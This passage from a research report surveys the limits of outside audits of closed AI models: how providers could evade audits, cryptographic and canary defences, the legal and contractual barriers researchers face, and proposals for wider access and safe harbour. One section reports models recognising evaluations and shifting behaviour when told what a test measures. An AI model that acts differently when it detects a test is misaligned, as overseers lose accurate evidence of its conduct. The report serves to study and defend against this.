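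The same mechanisms probably produce bias in closed models. OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, much like those in LAION, and current services still use language models to interpret prompts. The measured rates may not carry over, because they vary widely between platforms. Given the same request for a competent person, three platforms drew women in 28%, 0% and 42% of the images.

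The direction of a bias can even change between the training data and the output. Men outnumber women in LAION-400M, but Stable Diffusion XL drew women in seven out of eight portraits of a "person". OpenAI found that DALL·E 3 tended to draw women by default, whereas the librarians generated in Spennemann's study were mostly men. A company with a closed model may also use its system prompt to push against a bias, as OpenAI did when it instructed ChatGPT to vary people's traits.

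An auditor can still use an open model to decide what to look for. If a reward model makes women's clothing more revealing in Stable Diffusion, the auditor can check a closed service for the same pattern with matched prompts for men and women. If the pattern appears, the cause could be a reward model, the training data or prompt rewriting. To find out which, someone would have to train or run the system with and without the suspected part, as OpenAI did with its filter.

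## What tests from outside cannot establish

An outside researcher who suspects that a reward model has skewed a closed image generator can't remove the reward model and run the system again. Limits like this led Casper and colleagues to argue in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They gave several reasons, and outsiders' audits support some better than others.

### Rare behaviours

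A generative model accepts far more prompts than anyone could send, so auditors have to guess which ones are worth trying. Casper and colleagues point out that such guesses tend to miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. Without extra assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove that a failure never happens.

Anthropic expected its hidden limits on Fable 5's help with building language models to affect about 0.03% of traffic. An auditor sampling ordinary requests at random would have needed about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request (0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and any affected answer would probably just have looked mediocre.

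Auditors don't sample at random, however. Someone who suspected such a limit would ask about building language models. *AuditBench* (2026) suggests that this directed search can work well. An AI agent investigated models trained to have a hidden behaviour, then made ten guesses at the behaviour. The agent did best with black-box tools built into software that helped it use them. In one group of models, tools that read the model's internal activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but even at their best they did worse than the black-box tools.

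However, every model in that test had a hidden behaviour. An auditor of a commercial service doesn't know whether there is one to find, and so doesn't know when to stop looking. The test weakens the case that white-box tools are better at finding problems, but an outside audit that finds nothing still proves little.

Casper and colleagues give an example of what access to a model's internals could add. Auditors can use prompts to show that a chatbot panders to the user's politics, but they can hardly rule it out that way. With internal access, they could check whether the model's internal activity differs at all between conversations with liberals and conservatives. If it doesn't, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics.

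### Causes

Casper and colleagues also object that black-box access does not let an auditor study a filter separately from the model behind it. Outsiders have separated the parts of a system several times, but the following two studies depended on material the companies had disclosed. Naseh and colleagues used R1's published weights to run it without DeepSeek's software, and Spennemann compared ChatGPT's revised prompts with DALL·E 3's pictures. The objection still holds where a company discloses no such material.

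Even much deeper access may not show how a company arrived at a model. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) considers two ways a company can manipulate a model. It can edit the model's parameters by hand. Black-box tests do not reveal this, but an auditor with the training data and code would notice it. Or the company can train many versions and release the one that suits it. An auditor who reran the code on the same data would get the released model again and see nothing wrong. To catch this, the auditor would also need a plan the company registered before training.

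### Explanations

A language model's explanation of a decision often does not match how the model reached it. Casper and colleagues add that methods for inferring the reasons by changing the input and watching the output can also mislead.

Outside tests can show that an explanation of a model's behavior is false, as the Oversight Board's tests did when Claude broke its stated rule against making flyers about any political figure. Confirming an explanation is much harder. If Claude had refused to make any of the flyers, the results would have fitted its stated rule, but they would also have fitted a rule against all flyers.

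### Dependence on the prompts

Results also depend on how the auditor designs the inputs. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested hiring prompts on models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In earlier, simpler tests, an instruction not to discriminate had seemed to remove bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black and female candidates.

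This objection is the easiest to answer, because auditors can repeat a test with other prompts. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) used Japanese prompts, Japanese companies and the standard Japanese résumé format, and found the same bias towards women that Western studies had reported. The bias appeared in all five models and in both finance and healthcare. But this finding applies only to how models evaluate candidates, since the salary estimates that Keita and colleagues collected favoured men.

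Repeating tests on a large scale is expensive. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) had AI agents discuss questions from three fairness benchmarks, and counted a finding as consistent only if it was statistically significant on more than one. Some findings met this standard, but the study needed 8 million conversations with eight open models.

### When the provider recognises the auditor

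*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests as the minimum any audit needs. These tests provide concrete evidence about the actual system, however it works inside, and the paper calls their results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee holds only if the provider gives auditors the same system as everyone else.

An outside test can mislead if the provider learns what the auditors are checking. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters uncovered in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public archive of advertisements for scams. Meta found out which keywords and celebrity names they used, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads that came up. The regulators then found fewer scams, and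 Meta avoided the cost of checking all its advertisers. An ad archive is not a generative model, but a chatbot provider could also learn what auditors are checking, because it receives every prompt they send.

Outside researchers can find it hard to tell evasion from an honest repair. After Nieuwsuur reported its ten campaign prompts, Google and Microsoft blocked election questions far beyond those ten. AI Forensics had to write 100 new questions to learn how far the repair went.

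A company can evade an audit whose prompts are public. Suppose an auditor has published 100 prompts for portraits of professionals, such as "a surgeon at work", and an image service draws a woman for 20 of them. The company then makes the service draw women for half the prompts on the list and changes nothing else. The next audit finds 50 women in 100 portraits, but users, who word their requests differently, still get 20 in 100.

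The auditor can catch this by sending 100 new prompts of the same kind. These would produce about 20 women, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. But new prompts don't help if the company recognises the account, perhaps from a university email address or an unusual number of requests, because it can then return balanced portraits for every prompt that account sends.

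A company can also get by with changing very few answers. Godinot and colleagues prove that, to pass a test of whether two groups get positive decisions equally often, it has to change at least this many:

changes = (true gap − tolerated gap) × size of the smaller group

Suppose a hiring model accepts 60% of men and 50% of women. An auditor sends 200 applications from each group and tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points. To pass, the company needs to change (0.10 − 0.05) × 200 = 10 of the women's rejections to acceptances, which raises their rate to 55%. If only 40 of the 400 applications came from women, two changed answers would be enough.

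Auditors can plant canaries, questions to which they already know the system's usual answer, perhaps from asking through another account. With k canaries among n questions, m of which the company alters, the chance of catching at least one alteration is:

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

In the example with ten altered answers, five canary questions would catch the company 12% of the time, and 50 would catch it 72% of the time. These figures hold only if the company can't recognise the canaries and the unaltered system always gives the same answer to the same question. Chatbots often give different answers, so an auditor would have to ask each canary question several times to learn how much the answers normally vary.

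### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan's *The Bouncer Problem* (2019) asks whether users can tell from a provider's explanations whether it is discriminating. The title refers to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames something else, such as their shoes.

A lender can do the same thing automatically. It decides using, for example, the applicant's age, then constructs a substitute rule that ignores age but gives the same decision for this applicant, and explains that rule instead. No one can detect this from a single explanation, because such a rule always exists. Half of all possible rules that ignore age would work, since reversing any rule that rejects the applicant gives one that accepts them.

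Two applicants may be enough to show that a provider uses forbidden information. If they match in every permitted respect but get different decisions, no rule based only on permitted information can account for both decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair and prove that one exists if and only if the provider uses forbidden information.

The hard part is finding one. The researchers trained 30 small neural networks on a German credit dataset, then swapped four sensitive details, including age and sex, between real applicants. The decision changed in 4.25% of cases. They say that a tester would need 160 pairs to be 99% confident of finding an incoherent one, but if the pairs are independent, their own rate implies fewer:

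n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − 0.0425) ≈ 106

Swapping only sex and status changed the decision in 0.27% of cases, so a tester would need well over a thousand pairs to detect the effect. A provider that noticed so many similar requests could slow the tester down or ban the account.

The proofs assume a system that makes yes-or-no decisions, explains them completely and logically, and always gives the same answer to the same input. Chatbots do none of these things reliably. Two replies may differ by chance, so the auditor has to repeat both prompts. The Oversight Board did repeat the prompts for Claude's flyers, so the flyers come close to an incoherent pair, although there is no sign that anyone designed the false explanation.

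### Changing the model after the audit

A provider can also behave well during an audit and replace the model afterwards. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) studied a provider that answers honestly during the audit but may later switch to any model that gives the same answers to the audited questions. The auditor could detect a change in those answers by asking again, so the researchers examined how far the gap between two groups could move on questions outside the audit.

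The gap can be anywhere from −1, where the model accepts only one group, to +1, where it accepts only the other. If the provider can build a model that gives any pattern of answers at all, the range of gaps still possible after the audit is:

range = 2 − (share of group A tested + share of group B tested)

Testing 10% of all possible applicants in each group narrows the range only from 2 to 1.8. The formula includes how many applicants the auditor tests but not which ones, so no strategy for choosing them can beat random selection.

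A chatbot can receive practically unlimited prompts, so the tested share is close to zero and the range stays close to 2. This is a worst case, because a company that wants to sell a useful product can't give arbitrary answers to untested prompts. How much freedom the company has depends on the type of model. In experiments on three datasets, the most flexible models came close to the full range on two, while simple linear models left little room for manipulation on the two larger datasets.

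The theorem limits what an audit can show about later behaviour. A random sample still gives a good estimate of the gap on the day of the audit, but only because this setup assumes the provider's answers that day are genuine.

### Keeping the questions secret

In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption and let the provider receive all the questions at once and alter any answer. To detect manipulation, the auditor uses a collection of cases with known correct answers. A provider that alters its answers to look fair will get more of these cases wrong, and too many errors will reveal the manipulation.

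The defence fails if the provider knows which cases the auditor is using, because the provider can then always choose answers that look both fair and accurate, if such answers exist. The cases therefore have to stay private, which rules out public datasets. The method also needs questions with correct answers. An auditor can know that a harmless post should pass a moderation filter, but there is no correct gender for "a portrait of a doctor".

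The protocol that Godinot and colleagues proposed in 2026 instead hides which questions the auditor is asking. In one of their examples, the provider answers 2,000 questions and commits to its answers. The auditor then looks up 400 of them using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that keeps the provider from learning which answers were looked up. Because the provider can't predict which 400 the auditor will choose, it has to alter more answers than it otherwise would, spread across all 2,000, to be fairly sure of passing. The auditor is then more likely to detect the alterations using canaries.

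In the team's experiments, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. That comparison may overstate the protocol's advantage, because for an ordinary audit the team used the smallest number of changes that could possibly be enough, while for the new protocol it used a number that was certain to be enough but may have been larger than necessary. The protocol also needs the provider's cooperation, which a regulator may be able to demand but an independent researcher can't.

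### Models that recognise tests

A model may also detect from a prompt that it is being tested, even if the company treats all users alike. Disguising the account doesn't prevent this, because the clue is in the prompt. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

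A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found at OpenAI that telling AI agents they were in a test did not significantly change their performance. Telling them what the test was measuring did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions.

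If this carries over to bias audits, the most important factor is whether the model can guess what the auditor is measuring. Two résumés in one prompt that are identical except for the name make that easy to guess, while a model that sees only one of them per conversation has much less evidence of the purpose. But both findings come from safety tests of agents, so they don't show how much, or in which direction, a model would change its behaviour in a bias audit. A difference between plain and realistic prompts, like the one Karvonen and Marks found, isn't good evidence of test recognition either, because the added details may have affected the hiring decisions directly.

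### Countermeasures and their costs

The easiest precaution is to send new prompts without notice, but this makes results harder to compare over time. AI Watchman reuses the same Wikipedia pages, so its auditors can attribute a change in refusals to the system, but a company could tune its system to those pages. A reasonable compromise is to keep one fixed set of prompts and write a new set of the same kind for every round. If the service does better on the fixed set than on the new one, the company may have tuned it to the test. Other researchers can check the new prompts only after the auditor publishes them, when the company could tune the service to those as well.

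To hide who is asking, auditors can open accounts that look like those of ordinary users and mix the test prompts with requests for recipes and birthday greetings. The comparison of 20% and 30% refusal rates described earlier required about 580 prompts. If nine in ten messages are camouflage, it would require about 5,800 messages. Twenty accounts sending 30 messages a day each would need about ten days, and at $20 a month per subscription they would cost $400. The accounts may also break the company's terms of service.

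Auditors can test whether a company gives them special treatment by sending the same prompts at the same time from a known research account and from disguised ones. They also need to compare the disguised accounts with each other, because a service may vary its answers by country, subscription or chat history, or route some requests to another model. If the disguised accounts all get the same answers and the research account gets different ones, special treatment is a plausible explanation. If all the accounts get the same answers, the company may be treating everyone alike, or it may have recognised the disguised accounts too.

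Donated conversations are the hardest for the company to manipulate. If the chats took place before the audit began, the company could not have known that an auditor would read them. But the auditor doesn't choose the questions, so there are no counterfactual pairs, and relevant chats may be rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is about the subject of the audit, collecting 580 relevant ones takes about 580,000 donations. Donors are also unlikely to be typical users, and their chats may contain medical details or other people's names that the auditor has to remove.

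Donated prompts can still make a controlled test more realistic. An auditor can take a real request for career advice, remove the private details, and send versions that differ only in the name. UK AISI has used a similar method, basing test tasks on anonymised records of its staff's real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This makes the prompts look less like a test, but it doesn't hide the account that sends them.

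### The claims an outside audit can support

An outside audit can show that a difference existed on a certain date through a certain interface. The Oversight Board's results, for example, support the statement that in early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5, accessed through cloud services with their content filters off, refused requests for critical material about five restrictive places much more often than similar requests about five permissive ones.

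The test results don't support the claim that Anthropic wanted to protect those governments, because the refusals could come from something nobody at the company had noticed. They also don't establish which rule Claude was following, since speech laws alone don't explain its refusals about Taiwan.

If an auditor changes only the country in a prompt and, over many repeats, the refusal rate changes, the country caused the difference. But the test doesn't show what inside the system made the country matter, and more prompts of the same kind won't show it without some disclosure from the company.

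Outside tests also cannot establish that a model has no hidden filters or biases. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the Board's requests for critical material, which puts an upper limit on its refusal rate, but only for similar requests and for the system the Board was given.

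## What keeps independent researchers out

Researchers have to accept a provider's terms of service before they can prompt its chatbot, and these terms restrict much of what an auditor might want to do. Later, software may block an automated test, the company may withdraw the model, or the researchers may run out of money.

### What the contracts forbid

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They listed every clause in Anthropic's terms, the most extensive of the five, and looked for counterparts in the others. All five companies prohibited abuse of their platforms, a category that often included bypassing a model's guardrails. Davidson and colleagues conclude that studies of how easily guardrails fail would break the rules, however useful the results.

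Most of the other restrictions the researchers found affect people who use a model as a research tool. Anthropic bars systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI bars profiling people by their personal traits and requires its approval for national security work, though the researchers found no direct link for requesting it. A few of these rules could also affect audits. For example, a hiring audit asks a model to evaluate applicants, and it's unclear whether a made-up applicant counts as an individual under these rules.

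The study covers the wording of the terms but not how companies enforce them. Davidson and colleagues did not interview any researchers, so they can't say how many projects the clauses have stopped.

The current terms for ChatGPT and the Claude app are similar. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individual users outside Europe. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) were still posted in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks terms of service.

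| | ChatGPT | Claude app |
|---|---|---|
| Automated collection | No attempts to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" | No access "through automated or non-human means" without an API key or explicit permission |
| Reverse engineering | No attempts to "discover the source code or underlying components" | No attempts to "decompile, reverse engineer, disassemble" the service |
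| Safeguards | No bypassing of "protective measures or safety mitigations" | No "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures" |

An auditor can avoid the first rule by using the API, which is meant for automated requests. But that steers large studies away from the apps most people use. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* applies the second rule to API customers too.

It is hard to say what counts as reverse engineering. Someone who sends matched prompts and counts refusals learns how a service behaves, but not how it is built. The unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" is a harder case, because it revealed words that a hidden part of DALL·E 2's software was adding.

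OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" but permit "model evaluation and benchmarking", subject to limits on training rival models. The policies don't define safety testing. Counting how many surgeons an image model draws as women is probably evaluation, but measuring how often a filter stops violent prompts could count as either evaluation or safety testing.

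Google also prohibits "circumvention of abuse protections or safety filters". Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) says the company may make exceptions for educational or scientific reasons, but doesn't explain how to get one.

Anthropic has an even broader clause that bars users from doing anything the company reasonably believes exposes it to harm, "including reputational harms". Read literally, this would cover an accurate audit with an embarrassing result. That reading is aggressive, but it might still worry a cautious university lawyer.

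### Warnings, bans and lawsuits

An audit of refusals can look like misuse. Lipphardt's team, for instance, sent commercial models hateful statements in 13 languages. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring* page, the company scans Gemini API requests for hate speech and other violations, and keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days to detect them. Google's staff may review a project that consistently looks suspicious.

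The best-known ban of someone testing a generative model is Midjourney's ban of the film artist Reid Southen. In January 2024, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described in IEEE Spectrum how Midjourney could produce near-copies of film stills. They said the company had banned Southen after he reported his first results, and again after he opened a new account. Around the same time, Midjourney added a warning to its terms that users who tried to infringe copyright could face a permanent ban or legal action. The bans may have been retaliation, or Midjourney may have been enforcing a rule against copyright infringement, which Southen was testing for.

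OpenAI gave clearer reasons for hiding the raw reasoning of o1, a model released in September 2024 that reasons at length before it answers. The company cited user experience, competitive advantage and its own wish to monitor the reasoning. Ars Technica reported that users who probed for the hidden reasoning got emails accusing them of trying to circumvent safeguards and warning that they could lose access. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, who managed a bug bounty programme for generative AI at Mozilla, complained that the warning got in the way of his safety research. OpenAI's current policy prohibits extracting "protected reasoning" by circumventing safeguards.

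Companies can also use their terms against a tester in court. When OpenAI asked a judge in February 2024 to dismiss parts of the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, it accused the newspaper of paying someone to hack its products with deceptive prompts that violated its terms. The newspaper's lawyer replied that it had simply used the products to look for copies of its articles. OpenAI made the accusation while defending itself, rather than in a lawsuit against an auditor.

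The clearest legal threats against auditors have come from social media companies. In 2021, AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, ended a study of Instagram that used data donated from volunteers' feeds after Facebook said the project broke the platform's terms and hinted at more formal steps. Facebook denied that it planned to sue. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had collected posts for reports on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case the following year, writing that it was about punishing the group for its speech. The dismissal came after months of litigation that many university departments would struggle to fund.

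A handful of cases can't show how often researchers lose access. Many suspensions probably never become public, and researchers who drop a project out of caution leave no record.

### Technical blocks

Lipphardt and colleagues, who were comparing apps with APIs, tried to automate the app prompts using Selenium, a program that controls a web browser. They could not post any prompts and got an error message about protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic. They then entered every app prompt by hand, which may help explain why the study had only 100 prompts per chatbot.

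The researchers had also planned to use Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, so that each company whose chatbot they tested would also supply a judge. Gemini's API blocked every attempt for safety reasons. The block was probably not aimed at auditors, since the judge has to read the hateful or violent statement along with both replies, and a filter that looks only for such content would stop the request whatever its purpose. Still, a company's filter can limit which tools researchers use to study filters.

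For AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, researchers wrote 817 prompts about three German state elections in September 2024 and used automation to collect 598,717 responses. They could automate Microsoft's Copilot directly, but Google and OpenAI had put technical limits on their chatbots, so the team had to use those companies' APIs instead.

At two minutes per prompt, typing them all by hand would have taken about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work.

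The researchers could study Copilot's election block in detail. It stopped about 35% of questions in August and about 80% after they reported their findings to Microsoft. It also stopped about 80% of questions about the election process, but sometimes only 2% of those about parties or candidates. With Gemini, they found that 45% of the API's answers were inaccurate before the first two elections and 60% before the third. But the Gemini app blocked nearly all election questions, so few voters would have seen such answers. The researchers had no practical way to test the app at the same scale as the API.

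Companies have good reasons to keep bots out of their apps, since automated traffic is expensive and an attacker's script looks much like a researcher's. But neither reason explains why they couldn't give approved researchers automated access.

### Data and models that disappear

Urman's team planned to include xAI in its audit of prompt rewriting, but xAI stopped returning revised prompts before the team started collecting them. As the researchers explain in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, they could test only systems that returned the revised prompts.

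There is no sign that xAI stopped disclosing its revised prompts in order to avoid the audit. But the effect is perverse, because only the companies that disclosed theirs had their stereotypes publicly described in detail.

Researchers also can't check old findings about a model once it is retired. In January 2025, the same team found that DALL·E 3 refused 72% of political requests about China in simplified Chinese, 66% about Taiwan and 50% about Russia in Russian, compared with less than 17% for English-speaking countries. The rate for Ukraine in Ukrainian was 52%, so the filter may have been reacting to war and territorial disputes rather than shielding authoritarian governments.

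The team used only 20 political prompts per country and language, so the obvious next step would be a follow-up with more prompts. But DALL·E 3 is no longer available in ChatGPT or Microsoft's cloud service. GPT-Image-1.5, which the team tested in April 2026, refused less often and showed no major skew between countries, so it can't help explain the old pattern.

Companies sometimes withdraw a model so quickly that researchers have almost no time to finish their studies. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was shutting down Codex, a code-writing model used in about a hundred academic papers. After researchers protested, the company said they could apply to keep using it. When a model is withdrawn, researchers may still have saved outputs as evidence for earlier findings, but they can't run new tests on it.

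### What an audit costs

For text, the API bill is often the smallest part of the cost. The Oversight Board's study of criticism of governments used 13,524 replies. Suppose each was 500 tokens long and cost $25 per million tokens, which is what Anthropic charged for output from Claude Opus 4.5:

13,524 × 500 × $25 / 1,000,000 ≈ $169

If someone then spent one minute reading each reply at $20 an hour, the labour would cost about $4,500. AI judges would be much cheaper, but they disagree, and people still have to check a sample of their decisions.

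Researchers may choose a weaker model even when doing so saves little money. Lipphardt and colleagues chose Claude Haiku as a judge partly for its low cost, and recommend stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.5 to teams with more money. They needed about 800 judgments, each on roughly 1,000 tokens of replies. At Opus 4.5's price of $5 per million input tokens, reading those replies would have cost about $4, before any charge for the model's reasoning and answers.

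Images cost more, and budgets have visibly shaped these audits. For DALL·E 3, Urman's team tried to generate five images for each of its 8,960 prompts. At four cents an image, the list price for standard quality, that comes to:

8,960 × 5 × $0.04 = $1,792

Three systems at that price would cost nearly $5,400. For Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, the team generated only one image per prompt, which would cut the cost by four fifths. To save money on GPT-Image, it also chose low image quality and used a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, for the rewriting step.

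These cost-saving choices affected the results. The researchers had only one revised prompt per request, so they could not measure how much the rewriting varied from run to run. A small model may also rely on clichés more than a larger one. To keep the three systems comparable, the team analysed only the first DALL·E 3 image for each prompt, except when counting refusals. This left most of the images it had paid for out of the main analysis.

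API fees become a serious obstacle when researchers monitor models over time. If Dai and colleagues sent each prompt a hundred times to get small error margins, weekly checks of their three chat models would cost more than $1.1 million a year. Few research grants would cover that, so researchers have to choose between tracking many topics imprecisely and tracking a few precisely.

### Legal risk in the United States

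The main US law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. For years, researchers feared that this covered anyone who broke a website's terms. In 2016, Christian Sandvig, who had helped adapt discrimination audits to internet platforms, challenged the law in court with several others. Some of them wanted to test for discrimination on job sites by creating fictitious profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited.

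In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a website's terms would not by itself be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and therefore dismissed the case as moot. The ruling favors auditors, but it does not bind other courts.

The Supreme Court narrowed the law nationwide a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are entitled to obtain. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, and left open in a footnote whether only technical barriers can close the gate or whether a contract can too.

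An auditor who sends ordinary prompts from a valid account seems to face little risk of prosecution. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges based only on a breach of a website's terms, though a later administration can change that policy.

The law is less clear about someone who tricks a model into ignoring a filter. That person is allowed to use the service but is getting output the company tried to withhold. Opening a new account after a ban is riskier. In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, a company that kept accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter.

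Researchers also worry about US copyright law, which prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to protected works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. Supporters of AI research requested one that would let researchers bypass protections on generative models to study bias and other harmful behaviour, but the Librarian refused in October 2024.

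Researchers who bypass a technical protection have no exemption to cite if a company argues that the law against bypassing such protections applies. The lack of an exemption did not make such research illegal. The Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' problems came from the companies' control over their own platforms, and that an exemption would not solve them. A company could still have closed an exempt researcher's account.

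Breach of contract remains the most common risk. In 2022, an appeals court found that the data company hiQ probably did not violate the computer-misuse law by collecting public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. A university is less likely to be sued than a business that sells scraped data, and it might owe little because an audit causes little measurable loss. But a court could rule otherwise, and a researcher may not want to take that risk.

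### Legal risk in Europe

European researchers are in a somewhat better legal position. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise unauthorised access that involves breaching a security measure. Its preamble says that breaking a user policy or terms of service should not be the sole basis for prosecution. But member states can adopt stricter laws, so researchers still have to check national law.

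EU law lets the lawful user of a copy of a program observe and test how it works, regardless of the contract. This may be one reason companies restrict reverse engineering only as far as the law allows. The right probably does little for someone auditing a closed model, since a ChatGPT user has no copy of the program.

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same bans on automated extraction, reverse engineering and bypassing safeguards as its terms for other countries. Under the European terms, however, OpenAI commits to act "reasonably and objectively" when it suspends someone, and users can go to a local court under local law. Elsewhere, most disputes go to private arbitration unless the user opts out in time.

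But the European protections may not cover a research institute. For commercial or business use, California law applies and disputes go to courts in San Francisco. The terms don't make clear whether a university audit counts as business use.

An EU law also gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms. When Davidson and colleagues wrote in January 2026, it was unclear whether the law covered language models.

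### What companies offer researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic have run programmes that give researchers free API credit. OpenAI has offered up to $1,000 per project for research on subjects including fairness and misuse. Anthropic's programme has focused on AI safety and alignment, so a study of how the Claude app portrays different nationalities, for example, might not qualify.

The credit helps with small studies. At four cents an image, $1,000 buys 25,000 images, a little over half of what Urman's team set out to generate with DALL·E 3 alone. But it only pays for access any customer can buy, which doesn't include the filter rules, the instructions for rewriting prompts or automated access to the app.

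OpenAI can also lift some restrictions for specific partners. It considers the partner's identity, proposed use, safeguards and commitments. It may require written terms, and the exception covers only the approved partner and use. The only example it gives is national security and law enforcement work. An auditor could presumably apply, but would have to tell the company about the test in advance and lose the advantage of surprise.

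Microsoft took the unusual step of giving AlgorithmWatch basic data on how people used Copilot. In the four days around each vote, people made a few thousand queries that were probably about the elections. The researchers could not tell whether people were deciding how to vote or just looking for the results. They would normally have refined their request after seeing the first batch, but they mostly had "one shot" at asking for the right data.

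This kind of access can end quickly, as it did on social media. In 2021, X, then called Twitter, opened a programme that let academics collect up to 10 million posts a month. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *The Accountability Paradox*, describe how the company closed it in 2023 and offered researchers paid plans instead, which cost up to $5,000 a month for a tenth as many posts.

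## The case for wider access and the case against it

X could end its research programme because no law required it to run one. People who want firmer arrangements ask AI companies for more information about what happens to a prompt and for permission to test without risking a ban or a lawsuit.

### What companies could disclose

The least revealing step would be for the service to return the revised prompt with each picture and label each refusal with its source (a filter on the prompt, a filter on the output or the model itself). Outsiders can rarely identify the source of a single refusal. A revised prompt would show, for example, whether a rewriting step had asked for the traditional dress that Alsudais found in Gemini 3 Pro's pictures. OpenAI's API already returns revised prompts and Anthropic's gives a category for a blocked request, so companies would mostly have to give everyone what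 some programmers get now.

Publishing system prompts and a dated list of filter changes would reveal more, because it would help researchers tell whether and when a company changed something on purpose. An entry such as "2 September, stricter medical filter, all languages" might have explained why two GPT models began refusing pages on abortion. But it would not help with unintended changes, such as a side effect of retraining.

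A switch that turns prompt rewriting off for researchers would show how much of a bias comes from the image model itself. Suppose the model alone draws women 20% of the time. With the switch off, 200 portraits would measure that share to within about 5.5 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) ≈ 0.055

The test would cost $8 at four cents an image. Jahani and colleagues improvised a switch to turn off prompt rewriting by using a hidden instruction, but it did not stop all the rewriting. A real switch carries some risk, because rewriting can also be a safeguard. For instance, DALL·E 3's rewriting step removed the names of public figures. The company could keep its output filter on, but then researchers would see only the pictures that passed it.

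Refusal statistics would show how often real users run into a filter, which test prompts can't show because the auditor chooses them. Logs of the blocked requests would also show how many of the blocks were mistakes. Suppose one request in 10,000 is forbidden. A filter that catches every forbidden request and wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless ones would then stop about ten harmless requests for every forbidden one. An auditor can't calculate this ratio without knowing how rare forbidden requests are.

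Supervised white-box access would reveal the most. In one version, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, auditors can run any analysis they like on the model, including further training, but only through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. An auditor could then look for the part of the model that produces a bias, or gather much better evidence that a bias is absent. But to find out whether a reward model had skewed an image generator, the auditor would probably also need the version from before the company used the reward model.

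### Safe harbour

None of this helps a researcher whose account the company has closed. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to punish good-faith research. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney had banned, was a co-author.

In the legal part of the proposal, the company promises not to sue researchers who follow established rules for reporting flaws. Many software companies already make this promise to people who find security holes. In the technical part, the company promises not to suspend the researchers' accounts.

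The technical promise is harder to keep because a researcher's prompts can look like an abuser's. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let an independent body, such as a university, vouch for researchers in advance, or at least explain suspensions and offer a fair appeal. Either method takes some of the decision away from the company whose product is being tested.

A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. A film studio could still sue someone who generated its characters to test a copyright filter, and prosecutors could still apply computer-misuse law. The promise also protects researchers less if the company alone decides what counts as good faith.

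The group's follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of more than security flaws, and a centre that passes each report to every affected developer, since a flaw in one model often exists in others.

This suits a prompt that reliably gets past a filter better than it suits a statistical bias, because no single output proves a bias and people may disagree about the correct output. A report can also change a system before anyone has measured it, as Nieuwsuur's did with its campaign prompts.

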